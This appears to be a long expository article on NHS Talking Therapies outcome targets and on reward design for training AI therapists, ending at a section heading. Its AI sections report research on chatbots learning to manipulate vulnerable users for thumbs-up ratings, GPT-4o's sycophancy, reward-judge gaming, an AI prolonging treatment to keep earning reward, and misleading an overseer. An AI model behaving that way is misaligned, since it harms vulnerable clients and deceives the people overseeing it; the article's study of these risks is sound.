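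The newer targets are for reliable recovery and reliable improvement. NHS England's *Medium Term Planning Framework* (2025) raises both targets in steps, along with the number of people to be treated. The earlier figures in the table come from NHS Providers, a membership body for NHS trusts, and from NHS England's statistics for December 2025.

| | Courses of treatment | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
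|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier targets | 700,000 | 67% | 48% |
| Targets for 2026/27 | 805,000 | 69% | 51% |
| Targets for 2028/29 | 915,000 | 71% | 53% |

The March 2026 statistics use intermediate targets of 68 percent for reliable improvement and 50 percent for reliable recovery. Services met the improvement target that month, with 68.7 percent, but missed the recovery target, with 48.4 percent. To reach 51 percent, they would have needed about 1,400 more reliable recoveries among that month's 55,142 eligible clients.

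The targets rise by two points between 2026/27 and 2028/29, less than the rate can move within a few months. Ordinary recovery rose from 48.6 percent in December 2025 to 51.2 percent in March 2026. With about 50,000 clients each month, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.6 points. Therapists are unlikely to have improved that much over one winter, so the difference probably has more to do with which clients finished each month, or at what point in their treatment they finished.

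### Who never enters the calculation

The 50 percent recovery target applies to clients who were clinical cases at the start and finished a course of treatment, defined as at least two sessions before discharge. Most people referred to the program do not finish a course.

| Stage, 2025–26 | Number | Share of referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Referred | 1.81 million | 100% |
| Entered the service | 1.17 million | 65% |
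| Finished a course of two or more sessions | 674,683 | 37% |
| Recovered (estimate) | About 324,000 | 18% |

The estimate assumes that about 4 percent of those who finished treatment were not cases at the start, as in March 2026. The percentages are approximate because the rows count events during the year rather than follow a single group of people. *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report*, a commentary on the 2017–18 data, found a similar pattern, in which 60 percent of referrals did not complete treatment, mostly because people missed the first appointment or stopped after one session.

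*Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies* (Burke, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) covers four years of referrals in Norfolk and Waveney, an area in eastern England. In 31 percent of referrals with a recorded result, the service offered suitable treatment and the person declined it. In 22 percent the person dropped out, and in 12 percent the service was unsuitable and staff directed the person elsewhere. Services assessed recovery in only 26 percent of all referrals. Of those, 54.5 percent ended in recovery, which is about 14 percent of all referrals.

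It would be unfair to treat the other 86 percent as failures. Someone whose real problem is debt may need a debt adviser, and a single session of assessment and advice can be enough for a mild problem. Some of those who declined treatment may have recovered while they waited. But the calculation also leaves out anyone who came once, found the session upsetting or useless, and didn't return.

The official recovery rate includes clients who quit after the second session, using their last score as the result. This makes it stricter than a rate based only on people who complete the planned treatment. It is still more lenient than an intention-to-treat analysis because it excludes anyone who stopped after one session.

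### The case for measuring everyone

In his foreword to the manual, David Clark, the program's national clinical adviser, emphasizes how complete the data are. The program has start and end scores for 98.5 percent of clients who have a course of treatment. Before IAPT, therapy services had outcome data for fewer than 40 percent of patients, and those with missing data tended to have done less well.

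Survivor bias therefore probably made those services look better than they were. Measuring at every session largely solves the problem, because a client who leaves without warning has already given a recent score. The program also counts clients with no final score as not recovered, so a service can't raise its recovery rate by leaving out the scores of clients who are doing badly.

Satisfaction data are much less complete. NHS England asks services to give clients a confidential questionnaire at the end of treatment about their experience, and its *Service standards* say clients should never fill it in with the therapist present. According to the commentary on 2017–18, the answers were favorable, but few people returned the form and some of the data were invalid.

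Publishing every service's results also lets weaker services learn from stronger ones. *Implementing NICE guidelines for the psychological treatment of depression and anxiety disorders*, an early account of the program, argues that the first years had already suggested how poorly performing services could catch up with the best, which were matching or exceeding the expected recovery rates. A later finding was that clients with PTSD, social anxiety, panic disorder or OCD did better when their therapists used the questionnaire for that disorder. NHS England attributes this to therapists keeping their attention on the main problem. That is plausible, but therapists who choose the right questionnaire may also be better trained or more careful in other ways.

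Services can also use the records to detect harm. They must monitor how many clients reliably deteriorate, meaning that at least one score has risen by a reliable amount and neither has fallen by a reliable amount. Some deterioration would happen without treatment, but an unusually high rate is a reason to investigate. Clinics that collect only satisfaction ratings could not detect such a rate.

### Ways to raise the rate without helping clients

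Critics of the program worry that services chase the targets at clients' expense. Some of their claims have much better evidence than others.

| Claim | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Many clients who count as recovered come back | Documented in one area | Linked referral records, which don't show any intent to mislead |
| An earlier target encouraged brief contact over full treatment | Partly documented | NHS England's account of what happened under that target |
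| Official figures misrepresent dropout to meet targets | Reported by staff | Therapists' accusations in the press |
| Services select milder cases | Only possible | NHS England warns against it |
| Services discharge clients as soon as they cross the cut-off | Only possible | NHS England warns against it |
| Services use one-off workshops to turn an assessment into a "course" | Only possible | NHS England warns against it |
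| Therapists encourage clients to report lower scores | Only possible | Therapists see the scores and know the targets |

The staff accusations appeared in PoliticsHome, a political news site. Therapists objected that NHS England's data included hundreds of thousands of people who had dropped out without any follow-up. They were criticizing how the health service presents its results, not accusing therapists of altering scores. NHS England publishes how many people are referred, enter treatment and finish a course, so anyone can work out how many are missing. But a headline recovery rate of 50 percent could easily lead a reader to think that half of the people who seek help recover.

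The earlier target counted people who had at least one session. NHS England reports that it helped bring in record numbers of people, but that many never had a course of treatment, partly because services were receiving unsuitable referrals. In April 2024 the program began counting courses of at least two sessions instead. A service could satisfy the new rule with an assessment and a single workshop, which is why the manual mentions that tactic.

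NHS England's warnings show that the people who run the program consider these tactics plausible, but they don't establish that any particular service has used them or how much they have affected the national rate. The program has had a payment-by-results system that took clinical outcomes into account, which may add to the temptation.

#### Choosing clients

A service could raise its recovery rate by selecting which clients it treats. In Norfolk and Waveney, 70.7 percent of assessed clients over 70 recovered, compared with 42.6 percent of those aged 16 and 17. Recovery was also less likely in poorer areas. Earlier research cited by Burke and colleagues found that clients with milder initial symptoms were more likely to recover.

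Suppose 60 percent of a service's mild cases recover and 35 percent of its severe cases do. If it treats 60 mild and 40 severe cases, 36 + 14 = 50 of the 100 recover. If it turns away half of the severe cases and treats 80 mild and 20 severe cases instead, 48 + 7 = 55 recover. The service now exceeds the 53 percent target it previously missed, although its treatment is no better.

The same arithmetic applies even when services do not select their clients. A service in a poor town with many young clients could have a lower recovery rate than one in a prosperous retirement area, even if its therapists were better. In 2022–23, clients whose main problem was depression started with an average PHQ-9 score of 17.2, which is moderately severe and does not suggest that services treat only mild cases. Some individual services could still be selecting clients without this being visible in the national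 average.

#### Choosing the day of discharge

Scores vary from week to week, so the timing of the last session can determine whether a client counts as recovered. Suppose a client starts with a PHQ-9 score of 16 and averages 11 from the fifth session on, scoring below 10 in 30 percent of weeks. If her treatment ends at a session fixed in advance, she has a 30 percent chance of counting as recovered. If her therapist instead discharges her the first time she scores below 10 during the next eight sessions, her chance is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent.

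That figure is too high for a real client, because the PHQ-9 covers two weeks and one week's score is linked to the next. But the incentive still exists, and an AI therapist rewarded for the same scores would have it too. Requiring reliable recovery wouldn't help, because a fall from 16 to 9 is more than 6 points. The manual advises therapists to make sure before discharge that clients have learned enough to stay well and have a plan for preventing relapse.

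Researchers could check existing records for signs that services discharge clients as soon as they score below the PHQ-9 cut-off of 10. If so, unusually many final scores would be 9 and unusually few would be 10. This pattern wouldn't prove bad faith, because a conscientious therapist might also keep treating a client until she was below the cut-off. It would be more worrying if clients discharged at 9 often returned for treatment.

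#### Clients who return

The final score gives little information about how clients are a year later, and Burke and colleagues note that the program's long-term results are less well understood than its immediate ones. They used new referrals as a rough substitute for follow-up. Of 2,007 clients who had recovered in 2019–20, 39.4 percent had another referral to the program or to specialist mental health services within the next few years. Of 1,586 who had been assessed and had not recovered, 53.1 percent did.

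Recovery therefore seems to be a meaningful measure, since clients who recovered were less likely to return, though about four in ten still did. Many of these may have recovered fully and then become ill again, because at least half of adults who have one episode of depression may have another. Others may have returned early because therapy had helped them the first time. Some who didn't return may have been unwell but unwilling to try again, so counting new referrals can't replace a questionnaire sent a year later.

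The official recovery rate counts referrals rather than people, so a patient who recovers, relapses and recovers again after a second referral adds two recoveries to the total, rather than the one he would have added had he stayed well after his first course. There is no evidence that services exploit this, but they get no credit in the rate for preventing a relapse.

### What the records show without a control group

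Scott (2020), in *Ensuring that the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) programme*, objects to a review of ten years of results that concluded the program's recovery rates approached the 50 percent found in trials of cognitive behavioral therapy. Scott supports wider access to therapy but argues that this goal doesn't justify the existing services, which had by then cost taxpayers £4 billion.

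Similar recovery rates are weak evidence that the program works as well as therapy did in the trials, because the program's records have no comparison group to show how many clients would have recovered anyway. If 50 of 100 clients recover, the official rate is 50 percent whether 30 of them would have recovered without therapy or only 10. Therapy would be responsible for 20 recoveries in the first case and 40 in the second.

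Some clients would probably recover without treatment, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst. In the PTSD trials that Jayawickreme's team pooled, 36.4 percent of women on a waiting list improved by more than the measurement error. Those women had a different disorder from most of the program's clients and answered different questions, so the figure can't simply be subtracted from the program's 68.7 percent, but it does show that a large share of reliable improvements can occur without therapy.

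Comparing treatments within the program has a similar weakness. In four years of data, cognitive behavioral therapy and a form of counseling for depression had broadly similar recovery rates, according to the commentary on 2017–18. The two may work equally well, or one may work better but have a similar rate because therapists sent it more difficult cases.

The records are more useful for questions that don't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Researchers can use them to measure how long people wait, how many leave after one session, which groups finish treatment with severe symptoms, and whether a service's clients are deteriorating more often than they used to. Researchers can also use them to choose what to test in a trial, such as whether using the questionnaire for a specific disorder improves results.

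Researchers can sometimes construct a comparison group afterwards. *The impact of Employment Advisors in NHS Talking Therapies* (2026), an official statistical release, compares the pay and employment of clients who saw an employment adviser with those of a matched sample who had therapy alone. Pay is harder for a therapist to influence than answers on a questionnaire, and it can be tracked for years after discharge. Matching doesn't remove every difference between the groups, though, since clients who agreed to see an adviser may have been keener to work from the start.

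## Training AI therapists on replies and single conversations

A developer has to wait months to find out how a client's symptoms have changed, but can get a score for a reply within seconds and for a conversation within minutes. Users can say whether they liked a reply, or an expert or a second AI can rate its quality. Researchers have tried both kinds of score as rewards, almost always with a language model playing the client.

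### Rewards from users' approval

The easiest rating to collect is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings if some people give a thumbs-up to bad advice. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model whose developer had already trained it to avoid harmful replies. In a setting they called therapy-talk, the user described a problem, such as a temptation to take drugs, and strongly wanted to give in. The chatbot wrote one reply, and a copy of the same model played the user and rated it. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best and worst rated replies, then repeated the process with new ratings.

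When every simulated user liked encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage drug use, violence and theft. The researchers then made the users more realistic. In the most extreme version, 98 percent were independent people who gave good ratings to good advice, and 2 percent were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and gave good ratings to encouragement. The chatbot learned to use background information about the users to tell the two groups apart. It gave harmful replies to the vulnerable 2 percent and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else.

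An invented example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up only when an AI encourages them to do something harmful, and the other 980 only when it gives them sound advice. An AI that gives everyone sound advice gets 980 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone gets 20. An AI that encourages only those 20 and gives the rest sound advice gets all 1,000. To its developer, the rise from 98 to 100 percent approval would look like a small improvement. Someone who checked 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the harmful ones.

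Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem either. Adding examples of safe behavior did little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but this sometimes produced subtler manipulation. In a travel-booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

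Myopic training, in which only the immediate reward counts, would not have prevented the harmful advice in therapy-talk, because each conversation had only one reply. The experiment can't show how many real people would reward such advice, since the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond and chose settings where they expected problems.

A milder case involving real users occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened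 the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because the users approved. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because several things changed at once, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A theoretical paper, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sets out conditions under which people's recorded preferences can bias the reward and, in turn, change a model's behavior.

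Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, interviewed 18 Americans who used ordinary chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept a diary for four weeks. The participants valued being able to talk at any hour, cheaply and without feeling judged. But several called the chatbot a "yes-man", and many had written instructions telling it not to flatter them. One said, "I kind of wish my chatbot would fight with me a little bit more." Another said that its constant questions had made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist then resolved what the chatbot had made worse.

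The study interviewed eighteen current users and nobody who had already given up on chatbots, so it can't show how common these experiences are. Still, the interviews suggest that what people want from a chatbot in general can differ from what they reward in the moment. Someone who asks for honest disagreement could well give it a thumbs-down when it comes, and training on those ratings would use only the reaction in the moment.

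Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to take Monday's opinion more seriously. They propose an optional mode in which the AI acts as a coach, explains why it disagrees, and lets the user overrule it. Similarly, before exposure therapy, client and therapist agree on what the client will face and why. This agreement makes it fairer to challenge the client, but the developer still needs a way to score how good each challenge was.

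### A reward for therapeutic skill

Supervisors of human therapists already have fidelity ratings, which measure how well a therapist carried out a defined treatment. In *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) turned one of these ratings into a reward for training an AI to deliver cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT).

The researchers began with 106 written patient profiles, each describing a person's core beliefs, typical thoughts and behavior, and expanded them to 13,093 with the help of software. A language model plays one of these patients, and the AI being trained plays the therapist. They exchange ten messages, five each, which the researchers compare to 10 or 15 minutes of online therapy. Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then reads the whole conversation and scores it on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which runs from 0 to 6 for each skill, with 3 as satisfactory.

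The scale covers eleven skills. Huang's team dropped two because human raters agreed too little about them. The other nine are setting an agenda, asking for feedback, understanding the patient, interpersonal effectiveness, collaboration, pacing, focusing on key thoughts or behaviors, having a strategy for change, and homework. The judge also checks for four safety failures: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious trouble with daily functioning. The reward is:

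R = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₉) / 6 − 0.1 × f

Here s₁ to s₉ are the skill scores and f is the number of safety failures. A conversation with a satisfactory 3 on every skill and one safety failure earns 27/6 − 0.1 = 4.4, out of a possible 9. One more point on a single skill adds 0.17, which is more than the 0.1 the AI loses by ignoring a crisis. Still, the small penalty seems to matter. When the researchers removed it, the average rate of safety failures, as rated by the judge, was 0.43 instead of 0.13.

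For each patient, the AI holds four separate conversations, and the training procedure compares their rewards. If the rewards are 5, 4, 4 and 3, the AI becomes more likely to write as it did in the first conversation and less likely to write as it did in the last. Every reply in a conversation gets the same credit, so a clumsy remark in the best conversation is reinforced along with the rest. But the judge reads the whole conversation, so it can take into account whether a validating remark leads the patient to face her shame or avoid it.

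Huang's team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on nearly 18,000 of these simulated conversations. Two CBT practitioners then rated 20 conversations from before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which.

| Practitioners' ratings | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average skill, from 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Homework, from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Failure to address a crisis | 0.5 | 0.2 |
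| Failure to address trouble functioning | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Failure to address abuse | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Medical advice | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average rate of safety failures | 0.38 | 0.20 |

On the original scale, average skill rose from 0.9 (poor) to 3.4 (slightly better than satisfactory). Before training, the model mostly offered general validation. Afterwards, it more often identified the thoughts behind a patient's distress and agreed on next steps. A reward for technique can therefore teach an AI to do more than comfort people. But if the AI assigns a bus ride as homework, the judge scores the assignment and the conversation ends without the simulated patient ever taking the ride.

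The ratings are also a fairly rough measure of skill. Both practitioners rated the same fifth of the conversations used to check the judge. Their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.23 to 0.72 depending on the skill. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.56. An older study of the scale with human therapists found a similar reliability of 0.59, so part of the difficulty is in rating therapy itself.

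A model trained on an imperfect judge's scores can learn to raise those scores without getting better at therapy. Huang's team found some evidence that this had not happened with their model. Adding CBT jargon or making replies longer did not raise the judge's scores, two other judge models also preferred the trained version, and it did better even on the two skills left out of the reward.

The researchers also had the judge score 133 transcripts of counseling by human clinicians. Transcripts that others had labeled high-quality averaged 0.41 and those labeled low-quality averaged 0.13, so the judge can tell good counseling from bad to some extent. But the trained AI, a small model, had scored 0.59. This is more likely because it had learned to display the rated skills in every short session than because it is a better therapist than the good clinicians. The clinicians were not trying to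 score well on this scale and may have been using other methods.

In *The Thinking Therapist*, Tahir (2025) also ran into problems with judges. The study trained a small model in acceptance and commitment therapy, which helps people change how they relate to painful thoughts and feelings instead of trying to eliminate them, so it is a good test of whether an AI can learn to leave discomfort alone. Training on preferred replies raised the model's fidelity score from about 26 to 29 in simulated sessions. But Mistral-Large had written the training transcripts, and a version of the same model, adjusted to match human ratings, scored the results. Its ratings of empathy correlated at up to 0.87 with its ratings of fidelity. Perhaps good therapy of this kind is also empathic, or perhaps the judge formed one overall impression, as the parolees may have done of their counselors. Tahir had also considered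 using judges' scores as a reward, but dropped the idea after training repeatedly failed.

### From simulated patients to people playing patients

A simulated patient may be easier to treat than a real one. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) measured part of this difference in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. They used simulated patients to train a Google model to conduct first psychiatric interviews, which involve taking a history, considering possible diagnoses and suggesting a plan. These interviews are not therapy, but they require a similar balance, because pressing a patient too hard can damage trust and validating too much can leave important questions unasked.

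Thirty-two psychiatrists then played patients in text conversations with the model before and after training, and 15 others rated the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them. The trained version did better in 46 of 60 matched pairs. Its training with simulated patients therefore carried over to conversations with people, though these people were psychiatrists acting out a script.

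The improvement was smaller with people, however. When the same automated judge rated both kinds of conversation, training raised the score by 0.34 with simulated patients and by 0.21 with psychiatrists playing patients. The conversations with psychiatrists were also much longer, with the trained AI typically taking 60 turns, compared with 16 with a simulated patient.

The automated judge also favored the trained version more often than the psychiatrists did, choosing it in 55 of the 60 pairs after reading the same transcripts. In the other five pairs, the psychiatrists preferred the trained version. The judge's choices correctly showed that training had helped overall, but it was no better than chance at identifying the pairs in which the psychiatrists preferred the untrained version.

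| Study | Client in training | Client in testing | Who rated the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| Tahir | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| Huang and colleagues | Language model | Language model | Practitioners and language models |
| Schmidgall and colleagues | Language model | Language model, and psychiatrists playing patients | Psychiatrists and language models |

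None of these studies involved treating a real patient. In TherapyGym, the practitioners' ratings guard against a lenient judge, but not against an overly cooperative simulated patient. A simulated patient advised to ride the bus can simply reply that it sounds like a good idea.

### Rating a reply after several sessions

In CBT, a good reply in the fifth session depends on what happened in the first four. *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models, which score replies during training, can take this into account. It used 118 CBT cases of six sessions each, drawn from published examples, textbooks and simulated therapy. At each of 13,893 points in these cases, a reward model received a summary of the earlier sessions and the current one, the latest messages and some possible replies. The model had to prefer the reply from the original case to others that language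 models had written with subtle flaws.

The sixteen reward models chose correctly between two replies 65 to 86 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They picked the original reply from five options 40 to 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. Three CBT practitioners who judged 200 of the pairs agreed with the intended answers in 86, 92 and 94 percent of cases, so the best reward model did about as well on pairs as the practitioner who agreed least often.

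Choosing among five replies is closer to training, where an AI generates many replies and learns from those that score highest. A reward model that gives one flawed reply a low score may still give another a high score, and the AI will then learn to write more replies like the second one.

The way Zhou's team made the flawed replies is a problem for exposure therapy. They started from 21 kinds of negative experience that therapy clients report, such as a therapist who doesn't listen. But the list also includes unpleasant feelings during therapy, fear of the therapy process, and having more problems afterwards. A client who is about to ride a bus for the first time in six years will probably have unpleasant feelings and be afraid, and some patients have more problems for a week or so when they begin working on a trauma. A reward model could therefore score well on the benchmark by treating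 frightening replies as bad.

The benchmark doesn't necessarily encourage this. The flaws were meant to be real mistakes, and the original replies include behavioral techniques that may themselves be uncomfortable. Reward models were also worse at detecting negative effects of treatment (79 percent of pairs) than misbehavior by the therapist (86 percent), so they did not simply reject everything unpleasant. A better test would include pairs in which the good reply is the more frightening one, such as an invitation to ride the bus paired with permission to put it off.

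Zhou and colleagues also checked whether higher-ranked reward models picked better replies from 16 candidates. They generally did (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the test scored replies by how closely they matched the original therapist's reply in wording and meaning, not by clients' later health.

### How a reward for progress can prevent it

Suppose an expert approves when a man with OCD resists checking his front door for one minute, because this is a step toward recovery. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how an AI that maximizes this approval could stop the man from getting better.

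Their example has three states: a starting state with a reward of 0, an intermediate step with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, say 20. The AI can stay where it is or try to move on. An attempt to leave the starting state succeeds, say, 1 time in 100. From the intermediate step the AI can always reach the goal, and from the goal it returns to the start. A full round therefore takes 100 + 1 + 1 = 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best the AI can do. It does worst if it reaches the intermediate step and stays there, losing 1 at every step.

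Suppose the developer mistakenly gives the intermediate step a reward of +1. A full round earns 21 in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but staying at the intermediate step earns 1 per step, so the AI stays there forever and gets the worst possible result by the true reward. With these numbers, any reward above about 0.2 for the intermediate step would trap the AI, even though reaching the goal gives a reward of 20.

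Developers could easily make this mistake when they learn a reward from people's choices. Someone who compares two short excerpts of therapy may prefer the one in which the man resists checking, because it brings him closer to recovery. The usual method assumes that people choose an excerpt for the rewards within it, so it treats resisting for a minute as good in itself. This confuses reward, which is what a state is worth now, with value, which also includes everything good that the state leads to. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward.

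They apply this to an imagined AI therapist for OCD that learns its reward from comparisons of professional transcripts. In treatment, a patient normally starts by resisting a compulsion for perhaps a minute and builds up to longer periods. The AI earns a reward each time the patient resists briefly, but if it cures him, he leaves and the rewards stop. The AI could therefore keep asking him to resist for one minute and never move on to ten.

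No one has observed this in an AI therapist, but something similar has happened in a video game. An agent that had learned its reward from people's choices had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The formal proof covers only the three-state example, which has no time limit. A course of twelve sessions leaves less to gain from delay, and a well-meaning company would notice endless one-minute exercises and correct the reward. But the AI might then get stuck at another intermediate step, which the company would also have to find and correct.

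### Approval from an overseer who looks ahead

The trap depends on the AI adding up rewards over time. In the three-state example, if the start counts as zero, the true values of the intermediate step and the goal are about 18.6 and 19.8. If these values serve as the reward, an AI that maximizes its long-term total stays at the intermediate step and collects 18.6 repeatedly. A myopically trained AI considers only the next reward, so it moves from the intermediate step to the goal to get 19.8 instead of 18.6.

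In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues add an overseer's forecast to the immediate reward, so the AI can earn a high reward for proposing a bus ride that the client dreads. But it gains nothing by keeping her half-cured to win approval later.

The overseer has to judge each step by what the client can already do. Going a minute without checking is progress for a man who has never resisted the urge, but not for one who can hold out for an hour. If the overseer gives full marks for a minute every time, even a myopic AI will keep asking clients for just a minute.

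Approval can't depend on how the AI's own clients turn out, but the overseer can take as long as necessary to form an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets or entire research projects to do so. In their experiments, on tasks far simpler than therapy, the method could still work well when the overseer's foresight was noisy. Random errors tend to cancel out over many replies, but a mistaken theory of therapy is more dangerous because it produces the same error every time.

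Nothing in the training itself would correct an overseer's mistaken theory. Counselors who believed in breaking down denial would have approved of the hot seat, and an AI trained on their approval would have learned to humiliate people. An overseer who thought that more fear brings more benefit would have rewarded hyperventilating on the bus, which did not help the patients in Richter's trial. One who considered all distress harmful would have taught the AI to avoid exposure.

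An AI trained with MONA could not discover a better treatment by trial and error unless the overseer recognized its promise in advance. Ordinary training on long-term results might find an exercise that works for reasons nobody understands. MONA removes the incentive to learn such an exercise, as a tradeoff for keeping the AI from learning harmful strategies that nobody understands.

Finally, the AI can still gain by making a step look better than it is. Farquhar's team would let the AI explain its reasons before the overseer decides, but they warn that this can make such misrepresentation more likely within a single step. An AI therapist might learn to argue persuasively for every bus ride, even when the client is not ready. The overseer would need to know the client well enough to reject the AI's argument in those cases.

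## Symptom questionnaires as a delayed reward for AI therapists

An overseer with a mistaken theory of therapy may never discover the mistake without learning how clients are doing weeks or months later. Developers of therapy chatbots now collect this information, mostly with the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. A developer could therefore reward the AI when a client's symptoms fall, rather than rely on the overseer's forecast.

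### Trials with real users

Therabot is a chatbot from Dartmouth College, trained on example therapy conversations written by experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The chatbot prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

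In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. So, Sekizawa and colleagues isolated AI's contribution more precisely in a Japanese study, *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (2026). They gave 1,187 adults either a six-session online CBT course with AI feedback on the exercises, the same course with neutral replies such as "Uh-huh", or a place on a waiting list. People taking the course did not know which version they had.

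*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* describes a trial of 76 patients who were already waiting for NHS Talking Therapies in London. Researchers randomly assigned them to wait with or without a chatbot called Wysa. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of Ash, a model Slingshot AI built for mental health, but had no comparison group.

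| Chatbot | Compared with | Last follow-up | Depression score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 8 weeks from the start | Fell 6.13 points in 4 weeks, against 2.63 |
| Kai | Group therapy, waiting list | 3 months after treatment | 1.99 points lower than waiting list at 12 weeks |
| AI feedback on CBT exercises | Same course without AI, waiting list | 3 months after treatment | No significant difference |
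| Wysa | Waiting without Wysa | 12 weeks from the start | Fell 2.62 points, against 2.59 |
| Ash | No one | 10 weeks from the start | Fell from 15.5 to 10.2 |

The Therabot figures come from Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, which also reports that the Therabot group's symptoms were still lower at eight weeks. An advantage of 3.5 points is substantial. The trial compared Therabot only with a waitlist, though in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the researcher Nicholas Jacobson likens the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy".

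Kai's users ended up 2.17 points less anxious on the GAD-7 than students in human-led group therapy. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, which makes Kai's result less impressive. Dolan also notes that the lead researcher is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai. The groups did not differ on PTSD symptoms, for which the treatments with the best evidence ask people to face the trauma.

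Few of Kai's users seem to have found it upsetting. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports brief increases in distress in 4 of 336 users, or about 1 percent. Setbacks were far more common in the PTSD trials that Larsen's team examined, but repeated questionnaires pick up much more than adverse-event reports do, so the difference proves little. None of the chatbot trials shows that an AI can get clients through weeks of exposure therapy.

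Dropout weakens several of the results. The Wysa trial lost 30 of its 76 patients, and many students in the Kai trial had stopped responding by the three-month follow-up. So's team expected half its participants to drop out. Of the 305 Ash users, 160 answered at week ten. Hull's team had included only people who answered at least one follow-up questionnaire, so the study leaves out anyone who left before answering one.

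Pooled results are also uncertain. In *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* (2026), Huang, Li and colleagues combined 11 trials with 2,220 people and estimated an advantage of 0.46 standard deviations, with a plausible range from a slight disadvantage (0.10) to a large benefit (1.02).

### Alliance and use without improvement

People readily form an alliance with AI therapists. Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with human therapists. Kai's users found it as warm and professional as the students in group therapy found their therapists. Ash's users gave it an average of 3.96 out of 5 on an adapted Working Alliance Inventory. The review *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* reports an average rating of about 3.36 for earlier chatbots.

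Hull and colleagues sorted Ash's users by how their depression, anxiety, activity and social support changed. Nearly half, 48 percent, were non-responders. Their alliance ratings, on a scale from 12 to 60, rose anyway:

| Group | Share of users | Alliance at week 2 | Alliance at week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidly improving | 9.5% | 53.0 | 55.2 |
| Improving | 42.3% | 45.6 | 48.8 |
| Non-responders | 48.2% | 42.4 | 44.9 |

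The rating at week two explained about 9 percent of the variation in later depression, about as much as alliance with a human therapist does, though the people who improved fastest may already have felt better by then. The increase in the rating was not informative, because non-responders gained 2.5 points and the rapidly improving group gained 2.2.

How often people use the chatbot is an even less reliable guide. Among users who improved, more active days in a two-week period went with a larger fall in the PHQ-9 score. Among non-responders, each extra day went with a change about 0.2 points less favorable. This does not show that Ash harmed anyone, because people may open the app more in bad weeks and the researchers defined the groups partly by their PHQ-9 scores. But a company that rewarded its AI for frequent visits would also reward it for the two-week periods when some users were doing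 worst.

The Japanese trial gives stronger evidence because it assigned the AI feedback at random. People who received the feedback had 23 percent higher odds of doing an exercise in a given week, but their depression was no better than that of people who didn't. In an exploratory analysis, empathic messages in the first week predicted who would continue, while messages with advice did not. The AI version looked better in another analysis, limited to people who had completed at least three sessions, but people who persist with a course may be the ones who would have recovered anyway.

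### What developers say they train on

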